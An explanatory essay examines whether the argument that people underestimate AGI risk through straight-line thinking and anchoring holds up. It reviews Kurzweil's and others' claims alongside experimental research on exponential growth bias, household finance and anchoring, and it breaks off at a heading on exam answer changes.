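# Judging AGI risk by past trends: exponential growth, first guesses and experience in forecasting technology

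## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. Some researchers, company founders and writers think that AGI is close and could cause disaster, at worst human extinction. They often explain other people's failure to act on this belief by saying that people judge the future by what they have lived through, extend the recent past in a straight line, and stay near their first impression. On this account, these habits lead even preppers, who store supplies and learn skills to get through a disaster without outside help, to plan for blackouts and epidemics but not for AGI.

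Part of this explanation can be tested. For about fifty years, psychologists have studied how people project growth, and researchers can compare old forecasts with what happened. Another part consists of assumptions about AI, which experiments on human judgment cannot settle.

### Who makes the claim

The argument took its standard form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil that contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of technological progress with a "historical exponential" one. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Kurzweil said people assume that the next 50 years will bring 50 years of progress at today's rate. He said they do this because recent experience dominates their memory and because a short stretch of an exponential curve is nearly straight, which makes progress over the last year or two look steady.

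Kurzweil's favorite example was a Nobel laureate who had said on a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil accepted that the work would take a hundred years at the 2001 pace, but he held that the pace doubles every decade, so it would take only 25. That figure is exact if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end: 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the first half of the third. If the pace climbs smoothly, the answer is nearer 30. The same method gives his figure of about 20,000 years of progress for the twenty-first century, compared with roughly 15,000 if the pace climbs smoothly. Both corrections are small compared with the gap between these figures and 100.

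A bigger problem is choosing a unit for measuring progress. For computing, Kurzweil used instructions per second per $1,000, which he tracked across 49 machines spanning the twentieth century. Before 1950 the doubling time was three years, and it fell to two years by 1966 and one year by 2001. For technology as a whole, he relied on a list of milestones, from the first cells through the wheel to the World Wide Web, and whoever makes such a list chooses what to include. A LessWrong discussion, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, includes the complaint that he picked convenient examples and passed over technologies that didn't follow his law, and the fair reply that the complaint needs specifics.

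Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, made the same point more simply in *The AI Revolution* (2015), writing that we naturally think in straight lines but should think exponentially. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Urban added that people are biased to think "nothing that crazy is happening," because they see no reason why it would be happening now. This is a separate idea about how special one's own time is likely to be, and a person could hold it without thinking about growth curves.

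Recent versions of the claim cite current charts and the experience of COVID-19. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to improve much faster than people think. He wrote in *Import AI 458* that much of the world seems to be "in denial" about what the systems can already do (Clark, 2026). Clark has a stake in the technology, and he offers this as an impression, without data on how people reason. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* borrows an analogy from the philosopher Will MacAskill, in which people who followed the growth trend in early 2020 foresaw a pandemic while newspapers were still reporting low case counts. In early 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer based an essay on the same comparison, reminding readers that people stockpiling toilet paper in February 2020 had looked odd. *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, a skeptical account by Read,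 reports that the essay was posted on X and had 75 million views by X's count.

Some preppers have written about AGI in self-published guides. One, announced on LessWrong, attributes inaction to several fallacies: doing nothing or following the herd when one feels helpless, mishandling large threats because proof is lacking, and trusting one's own belief about the outcome without being able to rule out the others. Some readers who already feared AGI doubted that stored food would help. The guide's list does not include misjudged growth or first guesses. Another guide, *The Prep Window*, describes AGI as following an exponential progression that might squeeze decades of advances into months. It adds that people have always left looming crises to "someone else."

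The full accusation is therefore a composite. It is sometimes labeled the "first-guess fallacy" or the "exponential-growth fallacy," but neither is an established term in psychology or has a known author, and neither appears in the LessWrong announcement. The nearest established name is the "first instinct fallacy," which Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) studied in people taking multiple-choice tests, in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*. Most test-takers believe they should not change an answer, although most changes are from wrong to right. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller argued that this is partly because changing a correct answer leaves more regret than sticking with a wrong one. That finding is about questions with an answer key, and the mistake at issue with AGI is broader: settling on an initial estimate, or moving too little from it, when there is reason to revise.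 This is better called first-guess error. Anchoring, the pull of a starting number on a later estimate, is one possible cause.

### Straight lines, doublings and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per period. If it starts at N₀ and grows at a rate r each year, then after t years it is N₀ × (1 + r)^t. The time it takes to double, called the doubling time, stays the same however large the quantity becomes. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows applied this to world oil consumption, which grew by 7% a year until the 1970s and so doubled every ten years. After that it stopped growing that fast. Some sources, including *Exponentially counterintuitive*, divide 72 by the rate instead. *Exponentially counterintuitive* also notes that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand.

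*Exponential growth doesn’t mean what you think it means* (2008) points out that exponential growth need not be fast, contrary to everyday use of the word. Something that grows by 0.1% a year is growing exponentially but takes about 700 years to double.

Linear extrapolation means forecasting that a quantity will keep changing by the same amount per period. It can give higher values than exponential extrapolation for quite a while. An article in the journal Inference compares two series that start at 1, one that adds ten at each step and one that doubles. The adding series is larger for the first five steps, but after ten steps it has reached 101 and the doubling series 1,024.

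An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve. If a quantity starts at 1, nearly doubles each year at first and has a ceiling K, its value after t years is K × 2^t / (K − 1 + 2^t). It grows fastest at half the ceiling. Epidemics roughly follow this shape because an infection runs out of people to infect.

Suppose someone has seen a quantity take the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 in years 0 to 3 and wants to predict its value in year 10.

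| Forecasting rule | Value in year 10 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the average yearly rise so far (2⅓) | 24 |
| Repeat the last yearly rise (4) | 36 |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 | 91 |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 | 929 |
| Keep doubling | 1,024 |

The top two rows correspond to a distinction Urban drew between most people, who expect as much change as in the previous stretch, and cleverer people, who project the current rate. Both projections are straight lines, and the second is only a little more accurate if the doubling continues. The logistic rows show a different difficulty. With a ceiling of 100, the curve passes through 1, 2.0, 3.9 and 7.5 in the first four years. Ordinary measurement error would make these values indistinguishable from 1, 2, 4 and 8, yet by year 10 the two curves differ by a factor of eleven.

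A straight line that slopes upward also reaches any threshold eventually, so someone who uses one to forecast exponential growth gets the date wrong. In the example, the doubling quantity passes 30 in year 5, and the straight line based on the last rise passes it only four years later, in year 9. For a threshold of 1,000, the years are 10 and 251. The harm done by straight-line thinking therefore depends on how far away the threshold is, and there is no agreed scale on which to place the threshold for AGI.

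People also forecast from the past without extending a trend line, by using a base rate, which is how often something has happened among comparable cases. If a river has flooded in 5 of the last 100 years, the base rate is 5% a year. The comparable cases are called the reference class, and the forecaster has to choose them. If the river was dammed during those 100 years, for example, the forecaster has to decide whether to count the years before the dam.

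Forecasts about AGI depend mostly on this choice of comparison cases. Kurzweil's include the origin of cells and the emergence of DNA. Shumer's is a pandemic. Read prefers deindustrialization and the internet, slow changes whose effects never arrived all at once. *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are fundamentally disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than about AI itself. The newsletter *Is AI optimism just hope and handwaving* attacks one base-rate argument, which treats past survival as evidence of future survival. Past survival is some evidence, but it has a known bias, because a species that had died out would have nobody left to count it.

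### One phrase, two opposite mistakes

"Exponential-growth fallacy" can mean two things, one of which is underestimating where exponential growth will lead. The standard name for this error is "exponential growth bias". *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) links it to taking on too much debt, saving too little and reacting late to epidemics. The standard name is the safer term because researchers already use it in only this sense.

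The second meaning is the reverse. It is to work out how enormous something will be if it keeps growing at its present rate, and forget that it will run out of room. Kurzweil's own illustration fits both meanings. In the old legend, the inventor of chess asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Kurzweil tells the story to show how doubling creeps up on people, since the total reaches 18 million trillion grains by the last square. No emperor could have supplied that much. Schonger and Sele (2021) observe in *Intuition and exponential growth* that it is far larger than today's world harvest. The first half of the board takes only about 4 billion grains, which Kurzweil counts as one large field's worth, so the growth would have had to slow somewhere in the second half.

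Kurzweil answered this objection. He wrote that each method gives exponential growth until it has exhausted its potential, and then another method takes over. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and computing to keep growing by other means. His forecast therefore depends on new methods continuing to take over from old ones, each with its own S-curve. Forecasts of this kind have failed in other fields, including aircraft speed.

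The two camps misunderstand each other in *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, another LessWrong discussion. One participant says that people see a curve going up, think it will never end, and make foolish financial and personal decisions. Another replies that an exponential can be a good model of the current stretch, and that adding a bend without knowing where it belongs will tend to make the forecast worse. Both are right, and they disagree about how much anyone knows about the ceiling. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that every exponential ends but adds that it need not end when an analyst happens to be looking.

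### Three questions inside the claim

Anyone who says that straight-line thinking hides the danger of AGI is also claiming that people misjudge exponential growth, that AI progress is exponential, and that a judgment about risk follows from a judgment about growth.

There is extensive evidence that people misjudge exponential growth, but how they go wrong is less clear. Schonger and Sele report that researchers still disagree about whether people really think in straight lines or do something less regular that also produces low estimates. Some people who are unconcerned about AGI are probably not projecting a trend at all. In *adgeo's shortform*, the LessWrong user adgeo describes showing people a chart of rapidly lengthening AI tasks. Acquaintances who are fluent in statistics respond that past performance does not guarantee future returns. They can read the curve but decline to extend it.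 The same exchange appears in the comments on *If the superintelligence were near fallacy*, where one side wants the public to look at straight lines on logarithmic charts. Constant percentage growth is a straight line on such a chart, so those who expect the trend to continue are also extrapolating linearly, but on a different axis.

Whether AI progress is exponential depends on the measure. The chart adgeo uses comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a person would need. According to the post on underestimated progress, this length doubles twice a year, which would come to 20 doublings in a decade, or about a millionfold increase. Clark uses a chart of an index that combines scores from more than 40 tests. Such an index has no natural unit like hours or dollars, so whether its rise counts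 as exponential depends partly on how its makers scaled it. Clark expects further progress because performance has grown fairly predictably with computing power and data, and because companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing facilities.

Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) describes the industry's wider bet on three steepening curves at once: the technology, the demand for it, and the supply of chips, power and data. By contrast, Christoph Hartmann argued in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (2023) that AI would "quite soon" run into limits of computing power, algorithms and data. His general point about limits stands, but his timing now looks wrong. Clark's list of later advances includes a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and a system that finds unknown flaws in software. Evidence that people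 misjudge compound growth can't settle whether these trends will continue or when they will reach limits.

The step from growth to danger is the part of the claim that its supporters defend least. Kurzweil, the best-known critic of linear thinking about technology, was an optimist and did not take that step. He wrote partly in response to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had argued in *Wired* for giving up certain lines of research as too dangerous. Kurzweil agreed with Joy about what would become possible but not about what to do. He thought superhuman machines would probably seem to people like "transcendent servants." Fisher and Severini also treat whether AGI will transform society as a separate question, which comes before whether the transformation will help or harm. Expecting slower progress does not remove the reason to worry. Someone who draws the straight line through 36 and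 believes that disaster begins at 30 has as much reason to worry as someone who expects 1,024, though the disaster would come a few years later.

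## Experiments on how people project exponential growth

Most of the evidence that people misjudge exponential growth comes from experiments in which volunteers continue a series of numbers. In the best-known experiment, *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index of pollution in the upper air for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive prediction of the index five years after the last figure. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, because the series consists of rounded powers of the constant e. The correct answer is e^10, or about 22,000. On series of this kind, two thirds of the participants commonly gave less than a tenth of the correct figure.

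Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted a formula to the answers, and Timmers and Wagenaar restated it in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977). If a series grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it as though the factor were k × e^(βb), where β is the share of the exponent that they take into account. The flat multiplier k (α in the original) reflects how willing they are to write down large numbers, and it varied a lot from person to person. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw a table and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With k at 1, the formula gives estimates for the pollution index of about 400 from the table and 180 from the graph.

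Extending the data in a straight line would have been about as accurate. Repeating the last yearly rise gives 613, and repeating the average yearly rise gives 329. Showing people the data as a graph made their predictions worse. The typical prediction from the graph was below even 329, and it still is if k is 1.1, which raises it to about 290.

Explaining exponential growth to participants beforehand did not help either. People with daily experience of growing quantities did little better than others. Timmers and Wagenaar add that experience mostly raised k, meaning that experienced people wrote bigger numbers but were not much more sensitive to how fast the series grew. According to Medical Xpress' *Grasping exponential growth* (2020), earlier experiments had found that people who know about the bias still underestimate growth. If so, people who accuse others of the bias can still have it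 themselves.

### Falling series and extra data points

Timmers and Wagenaar wanted to present growth in a way an ordinary person could follow, so they inverted the series. For example, one can report a rising crime rate as a falling average time between crimes. The inverted pollution series is 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and the right answer for five years later is 3. Students in Utrecht had 30 seconds for each of 21 falling series. The best quarter extrapolated correctly, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65.

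Other students in the same experiment had to name the year when the index would fall to a given level. The right answer was always 1980. Even the students three quarters of the way down the ranking said 1980 or 1982, depending on the series. This is mildly encouraging, because AGI forecasts usually give a date. But the students had already seen the steepest part of the fall, whereas the steepest part of a technology's exponential growth is still to come.

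Students extrapolated exponential growth less accurately when they saw more data points. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same stretches of growth as three, five or seven points. The students had to predict the value after the same length of time again, if nothing held the growth back. For the stretch from 3 to 148, the correct answer is about 8,100. In the table below, the students' answers come from curves that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the data, and the straight line repeats the last rise shown.

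| Data points from 3 to 148 | Students' answer | Straight line | Simplest polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 404 | 737 |
| 5 | 437 | 520 | 2,625 |
| 7 | 317 | 580 | 4,035 |

The students gave lower answers when they saw more data points, whereas extending the last rise would have given higher ones. A straight line from the first point to the last gives 293 however many points lie between, so it can't explain the pattern either. Wagenaar and Timmers thought people judge growth by the gaps between neighboring figures, which are smaller when more figures lie between the first and the last. Seeing fewer points gave students a general feeling that the number would be large but no better sense of the growth rate, and β in the fitted formula stayed near zero throughout.

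The last column of the table shows the predictions of a rival theory. The psychologist Gregory Jones had proposed that people fit a polynomial (a curve built from powers of time, such as its square or cube) to the figures and extend it. With three points, the predictions closely match the students' answers, but with five or seven they are far too high. Jones still defended the theory in *Perception of inflation* (1984), arguing from a reanalysis of another researcher's data that a polynomial account fitted better than a misjudged exponential. People might use a simple polynomial however many points they see, which would avoid the theory's worst errors in the table but still wouldn't explain why the answers fell.

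Wagenaar and Timmers (1979) also ran experiments without numbers, in which participants judged how fast duckweed was covering a pond. Again, more frequent observations made their extrapolations worse. If this carries over to AI, someone who reads about every new model may be less struck by the overall pace than someone who checks once a year. That is a guess, since the participants were judging ponds and pollution.

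### Putting a number on the bias

Economists became interested because savings and debts compound. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) models a biased person as perceiving growth at a rate i over t periods as (1 + i)^((1−θ)t) instead of (1 + i)^t, as if fewer periods had passed. An unbiased person has θ = 0.

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), model the bias by imagining someone who lets a share α of the interest compound and keeps the rest as cash that earns nothing. With interest rate i, a person with this bias thinks savings will grow over t periods by a factor of (1 + αi)^t + (1 − α)it. This is the correct value when α = 1 and simple interest, which grows in a straight line, when α = 0.

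The table compares the formulas over ten doublings, with a growth rate of 100% per period. The last column shows when the person expects the quantity to reach a thousand times its starting value.

| Perception | After 1 period | After 10 periods | Periods to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1,024 | 10.0 |
| Stango and Zinman, θ = 0.3 | 1.6 | 128 | 14.2 |
| Levy and Tasoff, α = 0.6 | 2 | 114 | 14.7 |
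| Levy and Tasoff, α = 0 | 2 | 11 | 999 |

The two formulas agree fairly well over ten periods but differ over one. Stango and Zinman's formula predicts errors even after one period. However, there is no compounding to neglect at that point, and three quarters of Levy and Tasoff's sample gave exactly the right answer.

The formulas also give different predictions for decline, and neither fits all the results. Something that loses 10% a year keeps 59% of its value after five years. Someone with θ = 0.3 expects 69%, and someone with α = 0 expects 50%. Levy and Tasoff report that people guess too low. On the steepest falls, though, Timmers and Wagenaar's students seem to have guessed too high. For one series that should have ended just below 2, the researchers' fitted values put the median guess at about 6.

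Levy and Tasoff's formula, unlike Stango and Zinman's, gives different predictions depending on whether growth is described by the year or by the month. Doubling every year is the same as growing by 5.9% every month, and in Stango and Zinman's formula a person with θ = 0.3 expects a factor of 128 after ten years either way. In Levy and Tasoff's, shorter periods mean more compounding to overlook, so a person with α = 0 expects a factor of 11 when thinking in years but only 8 when thinking in months.

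To measure α, Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans ten questions about the relative value of two investments. They paid participants for accuracy. Participants answered online, so they could use a calculator or ask a friend. About a third still had a measured α of 0, and 96% were below 1. Levy and Tasoff first reported the median as 0.6, but in a later paper they gave 0.60 as the mean and 0.53 as the median. The bias was unrelated to age or education.

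To see how the bias could affect beliefs about AGI, suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every year and that AGI is ten doublings away. A person with α = 0.6 would underestimate the level in year ten by a factor of nine, but would expect AGI less than five years too late. At α = 0.53, the error would be about six years. Only the third of people with no feel for compounding would expect AGI to be centuries away. For most people, then, a bias of the measured size would explain why they expect AGI in the 2040s when someone else expects it in the 2030s, but not why they expect nothing to happen.

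### Debts and savings

At ordinary interest rates the errors are smaller. In an example from Levy and Tasoff's 2012 draft, a dollar that earns 9% for ten years grows to $2.37, while a fully biased person expects $1.90. Errors about debts can be larger because the rates are higher. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, Stango and Zinman gave consumers a stream of loan payments and asked what annual interest rate it implied. When the true rate was 50%, the typical consumer's answer was about thirty percentage points too low.

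People who make larger errors also have worse finances. Stango and Zinman found that more-biased households borrow more, save less and prefer shorter loans and investments, even after allowing for a long list of household characteristics. They used American consumer finance surveys from 1977 and 1983 and measured bias with a single question about interest rates. Levy and Tasoff object that nobody paid the respondents for accuracy, that the question took several steps of arithmetic, and that the answer depended partly on what people thought loans usually cost. Using a measure that avoids most of these problems, they still found that full accuracy, compared with full bias, is associated with 55–90% more accumulated assets, holding income, education and age fixed.

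It is hard to say how much the bias reduces saving, because people who already have savings see compound interest at work every year and may learn from it. Goda, Levy and colleagues, in *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, estimate that removing both this bias and the tendency to overvalue the present would be associated with 12% more retirement savings. Correcting for measurement error could raise the figure to as much as 70%, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain even if the link is causal.

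The best sign of a causal link comes from a change in the law. Levy and Tasoff describe a 2011 study in which Stango and Zinman found that the rates paid by the most-biased and least-biased borrowers moved closer together after the US government began to enforce the disclosure of interest rates. Before that, lenders had apparently been charging more to people who couldn't work out the rate for themselves. This is good evidence that misjudging compounding costs people money outside the laboratory, but the loans had a fixed rate set by contract, and technology forecasters never have a fixed rate to work from.

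### Confidence in the answers

*Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) tested whether people want help with compounding, as those who know it is difficult might. Without calculators, students at the Claremont Colleges in California answered 32 questions about growing investments. A computer then picked one question for payment. A perfect answer earned $25, and an answer more than 50% off earned nothing. Before giving their final answers, the students stated the most they would pay for the correct answer.

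The 48 students in the main comparison earned an average of $11.33 without help, so the correct answer was worth about $13.70 to them, but they offered only $5.70 for it. By this measure 86% were overconfident, and the most biased students tended to be the most overconfident. Levy and Tasoff also calculated that students who knew how scattered their answers were, but not that they leaned in one direction, should have offered about $11. The students were therefore overestimating their precision as well as missing the bias.

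Students also offered about $4.50 for the use of a spreadsheet. Those who received one earned 14 cents more than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On nearly half the questions, students valued the spreadsheet as highly as the answer.

The sample was small, and some students may have bid low because they enjoy puzzles rather than because they were confident. But Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, also found that people strongly overestimate their accuracy. They separated arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual errors. The amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic was almost unrelated to how much it would help them.

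Stango and Zinman's findings are harder to reconcile with the laboratory result, because the more biased households used financial advice more and gained more from it. Perhaps advice from a bank or a relative feels free, whereas the students had to name a price for it. Or perhaps people learn over the years that they are bad with money without learning what they get wrong. Either way, unwillingness to take advice looks less general than that result suggests. People may also not know whom to consult about AGI, because experts disagree about it.

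### Graphs and logarithmic axes

People projected exponential growth badly from graphs in experiments in the 1970s, and graphs have not helped much since. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students the beginnings of two curves and asked which would reach the edge of the figure sooner. Both curves always reached it at the same time, but in 67% of the choices students picked the curve whose movement was mostly over rather than the one that was still nearly flat and about to steepen. Levy and Tasoff later showed some participants a graph of money growing at the relevant rate, and it had no effect on their answers.

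Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend scatterplots. They varied the underlying trend, the amount of noise, the vertical axis, and whether people answered by pointing or by naming a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy, whether they pointed or gave a number. A model in which people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which grows with the square of time, could reproduce the errors. Jones had proposed a similar explanation. A quadratic forecast is closer to exponential growth than a straight line is, but still falls far short. Over ten periods, a quadratic might grow a hundredfold, while a quantity that doubles every period grows about a thousandfold.

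People underestimated the growth less when they knew more mathematics, when Ciccione and colleagues showed them a clean curve instead of noisy points, and when the graph had a logarithmic axis. A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people are good at extending.

However, logarithmic axes can make graphs harder to understand. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, showed people the same epidemic data on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Those who saw the logarithmic graph understood it less well, and the choice of axis changed how worried people were and which policies they wanted. Romano and colleagues recommend linear axes for the public. *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, which compares students of the humanities with students of the formal sciences, likewise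 reports that an axis used in the wrong context can strongly affect how people interpret the data.

The results are compatible because the tasks differ. A logarithmic axis helps people continue a trend but makes it harder to see how large the quantity is or how much it rose last week, since a rise from 10 to 100 takes up as much space as one from 10,000 to 100,000. Advocates who want the public to look at straight lines on logarithmic charts of AI progress are therefore partly right. The charts will probably improve people's guesses about where the line goes next, but may leave them with a poor sense of how big that change would be, which is what the advocates want them to worry about.

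### Why people guess low

The simplest explanation, that people extend a series in a straight line, fits only some of the results. It fits about a third of Levy and Tasoff's Americans, who treated compound interest as simple interest, but not most of the others, and it fails badly with falling series. In the series that falls from 22,026 to 403, the last drop is 694, so anyone repeating it would predict a negative number within a year. Timmers and Wagenaar's students did not do this. Knowing that an index can't fall below zero would have stopped them from writing a negative number, but that knowledge alone would not have led the best quarter of them to the right answer.

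Anchoring may explain some of the remaining error. People who have just read 3, 7 and 20 have small numbers in mind, far from 22,000, whereas people who read down from 22,026 to 403 are already near the answer. Timmers and Wagenaar took the idea for their falling series from Tversky and Kahneman, who had found that people estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1 much more accurately than the same product in ascending order. Anchoring on the early values would also explain why Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants differed mainly in k. The series gave them so little help in finding the right range that the better guessers were just those willing to guess higher.

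Poor arithmetic plays a part too. When Levy and Tasoff asked what an account would be worth after regular deposits, a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the deposits. Those people had trouble with addition, so their answers are weak evidence of how people project exponential growth. But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because calculators and spreadsheets haven't removed the bias, and Ciccione and colleagues found it in people who only had to point to their answer.

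*Children's intuitive mathematics (2007)*, a study of 160 children and adults, found that 13-year-olds and adults estimated exponential growth in line with the correct values, and that even nine-year-olds expected it to outpace linear growth. The bias therefore depends on the task, and it is too strong to say that the human mind cannot grasp exponentials.

A fair objection is that made-up series reveal little about real forecasts. The students in Utrecht and Leiden had 20 or 30 seconds per problem, and those in Utrecht were told not to use formal mathematics. People making serious forecasts have more time and can look up what others think. The experimenters also guaranteed that the growth would continue, and without that guarantee there is no correct answer by which to judge an estimate too low. Participants who did not believe that pollution could rise more than seven-thousandfold in nine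 years were being sensible, but they scored badly. People may damp trends in the laboratory because doing so often serves them well outside it.

The household studies address part of the objection, since people in them had time, tools and money at stake. The part about the guarantee still stands, because a loan contract also fixes the growth rate in advance, whereas nobody has fixed it for AI.

The error also increases with the speed of growth. At 7% a year for ten years, a person with α = 0.6 expects growth by a factor of 1.79 instead of 1.97, which is only 9% too low. At 100% a year, the same person's estimate is 89% too low. Most quantities people deal with in ordinary life, such as prices, wages and savings, grow slowly enough that the bias does little harm over a decade. The pollution index grew by about 170% a year, which looks unrealistically fast for pollution, but the length of the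 tasks that AI systems can complete grows by 300% a year if it doubles twice a year.

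## Experiments on first guesses and how far people revise them

The multiplication problem behind Timmers and Wagenaar's falling series is also the best-known example of people staying too close to a starting point. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe giving high school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. The median guess was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, while the correct answer is 40,320.

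Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people multiply the first few numbers from left to right, run out of time, and adjust the result upward by too little. The table shows the running totals.

| Numbers multiplied so far | Ascending | Descending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 56 |
| 3 | 6 | 336 |
| 4 | 24 | 1,680 |
| 5 | 120 | 6,720 |
| 8 (the answer) | 40,320 | 40,320 |
| Median guess | 512 | 2,250 |

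Nobody recorded how many numbers the students multiplied before guessing. If those given the ascending product multiplied the first four, they reached 24 and still had to multiply it by 1,680. Their median guess was only about 21 times 24. The task therefore combines two errors, because people start from a number that is too small and then adjust it too little for how fast the product grows. They were not simply extending a straight line, since adding the last rise of 18 four more times would have given them 96.

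The growth seems to matter more than the starting point. In *Calibration information reduces bias during estimation of factorials*, Bye, Marupudi and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 140 people, who again guessed far too low. The order of the numbers made no significant difference between the groups, and mattered only when the same people went on to estimate the product in the other order.

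Bye and colleagues then told some participants that the product of the numbers up to 6 is 720, and told others that the product up to 10 is 3,628,800. The people who learned the smaller product gave a median estimate of about 2,700 for the product of the numbers up to 8. That is less than 4 times 720, while the correct answer is 56 times 720. The people who learned the larger product gave a median of 38,000, which is nearly right. Timmers and Wagenaar's students similarly did better with falling series. So people adjusted well when going down from a large number but badly when going up from a small one, and forecasting a growing technology always requires going up.

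### How a starting number affects an estimate

Anchoring also occurs when people estimate quantities that aren't growing. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65, although everyone could see that the number was arbitrary. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

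People often supply the starting number themselves. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich give the example of guessing the year George Washington became president. Few people know it, but most Americans know that their country declared independence in 1776. They start there, realize that it is too early, and move forward to a date that sounds plausible. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich report that people tend to stop at the first plausible answer unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. Someone who would accept any year from 1783 to 1795 will therefore say something like 1783, though the right answer is 1789.

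Estimates of when AGI will arrive could go wrong in the same way. Suppose two people both find any year from 2040 to 2070 plausible. The one who starts from 2100 and works backward will stop near 2070, while the one who starts from next year and works forward will stop near 2040. Anchoring can therefore affect people who expect AGI soon as well as people who don't.

In a rival account, which Tam (2014) traces to the psychologists Mussweiler and Strack, considering whether the answer might be 65% automatically makes people think of facts that would fit a high figure, such as all the African countries they can name. Those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate, so the first number can influence it without any deliberate adjustment. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) applies the adjustment account to numbers that people came up with themselves and know to be wrong, and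 the rival account to uncertain numbers provided by an experimenter. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found that people do adjust from an experimenter's number, but that the adjustment is hard to detect because people often don't know whether to go up or down. These researchers consider the two accounts complementary.

Neither account has done well in recent tests. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should end up closer to the starting number. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues looked for this effect in four studies with 898 people and did not find it. They would discard the current version of the model, though they still think some kind of adjustment is the most promising explanation. They also cite a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues on failures to replicate a key result of the rival account. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment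 Heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one failed and one mixed attempt to repeat Epley and Gilovich's 2006 work. In the failed attempt, warning people about anchoring did not change how far they adjusted.

The anchoring effect is among the most reliable in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues tested 13 findings on more than 6,000 people in 36 groups. They asked four anchoring questions, including ones about the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and found the effect on every question in every group. Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and estimated the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who saw a high number gives a higher estimate than a random person who saw a low one about 72% of the time.

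However, Schley and Weingarten found weak effects, or none, when the number was random or when people had merely come across it beforehand. The wheel of fortune is therefore not typical, and most of the anchoring that replicates well involves numbers that people could reasonably take as a hint. Someone who starts from a well-known expert's date for AGI is influenced by an anchor, but that date is also information about when AGI might arrive.

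In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues draw on more than 50,000 estimates to argue that existing measures of how prone a person is to anchoring do not work. On this evidence, nobody can say that people who dismiss AGI are more prone to anchoring than people who fear it.

Anchoring can make a danger seem larger as well as smaller. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. Drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red has a probability of 48%. Drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red has a probability of 52%. Most people preferred the 48% bet to a 50% bet, and the 50% bet to the 52% bet. They had apparently started from the chance of red on a single draw, 90% or 10%, and adjusted too little. People who do this will underestimate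 a disaster that could happen in any of several unlikely ways, and overestimate one that requires a long series of likely steps. People disagree about which of these AGI resembles.

### Changing answers in exams

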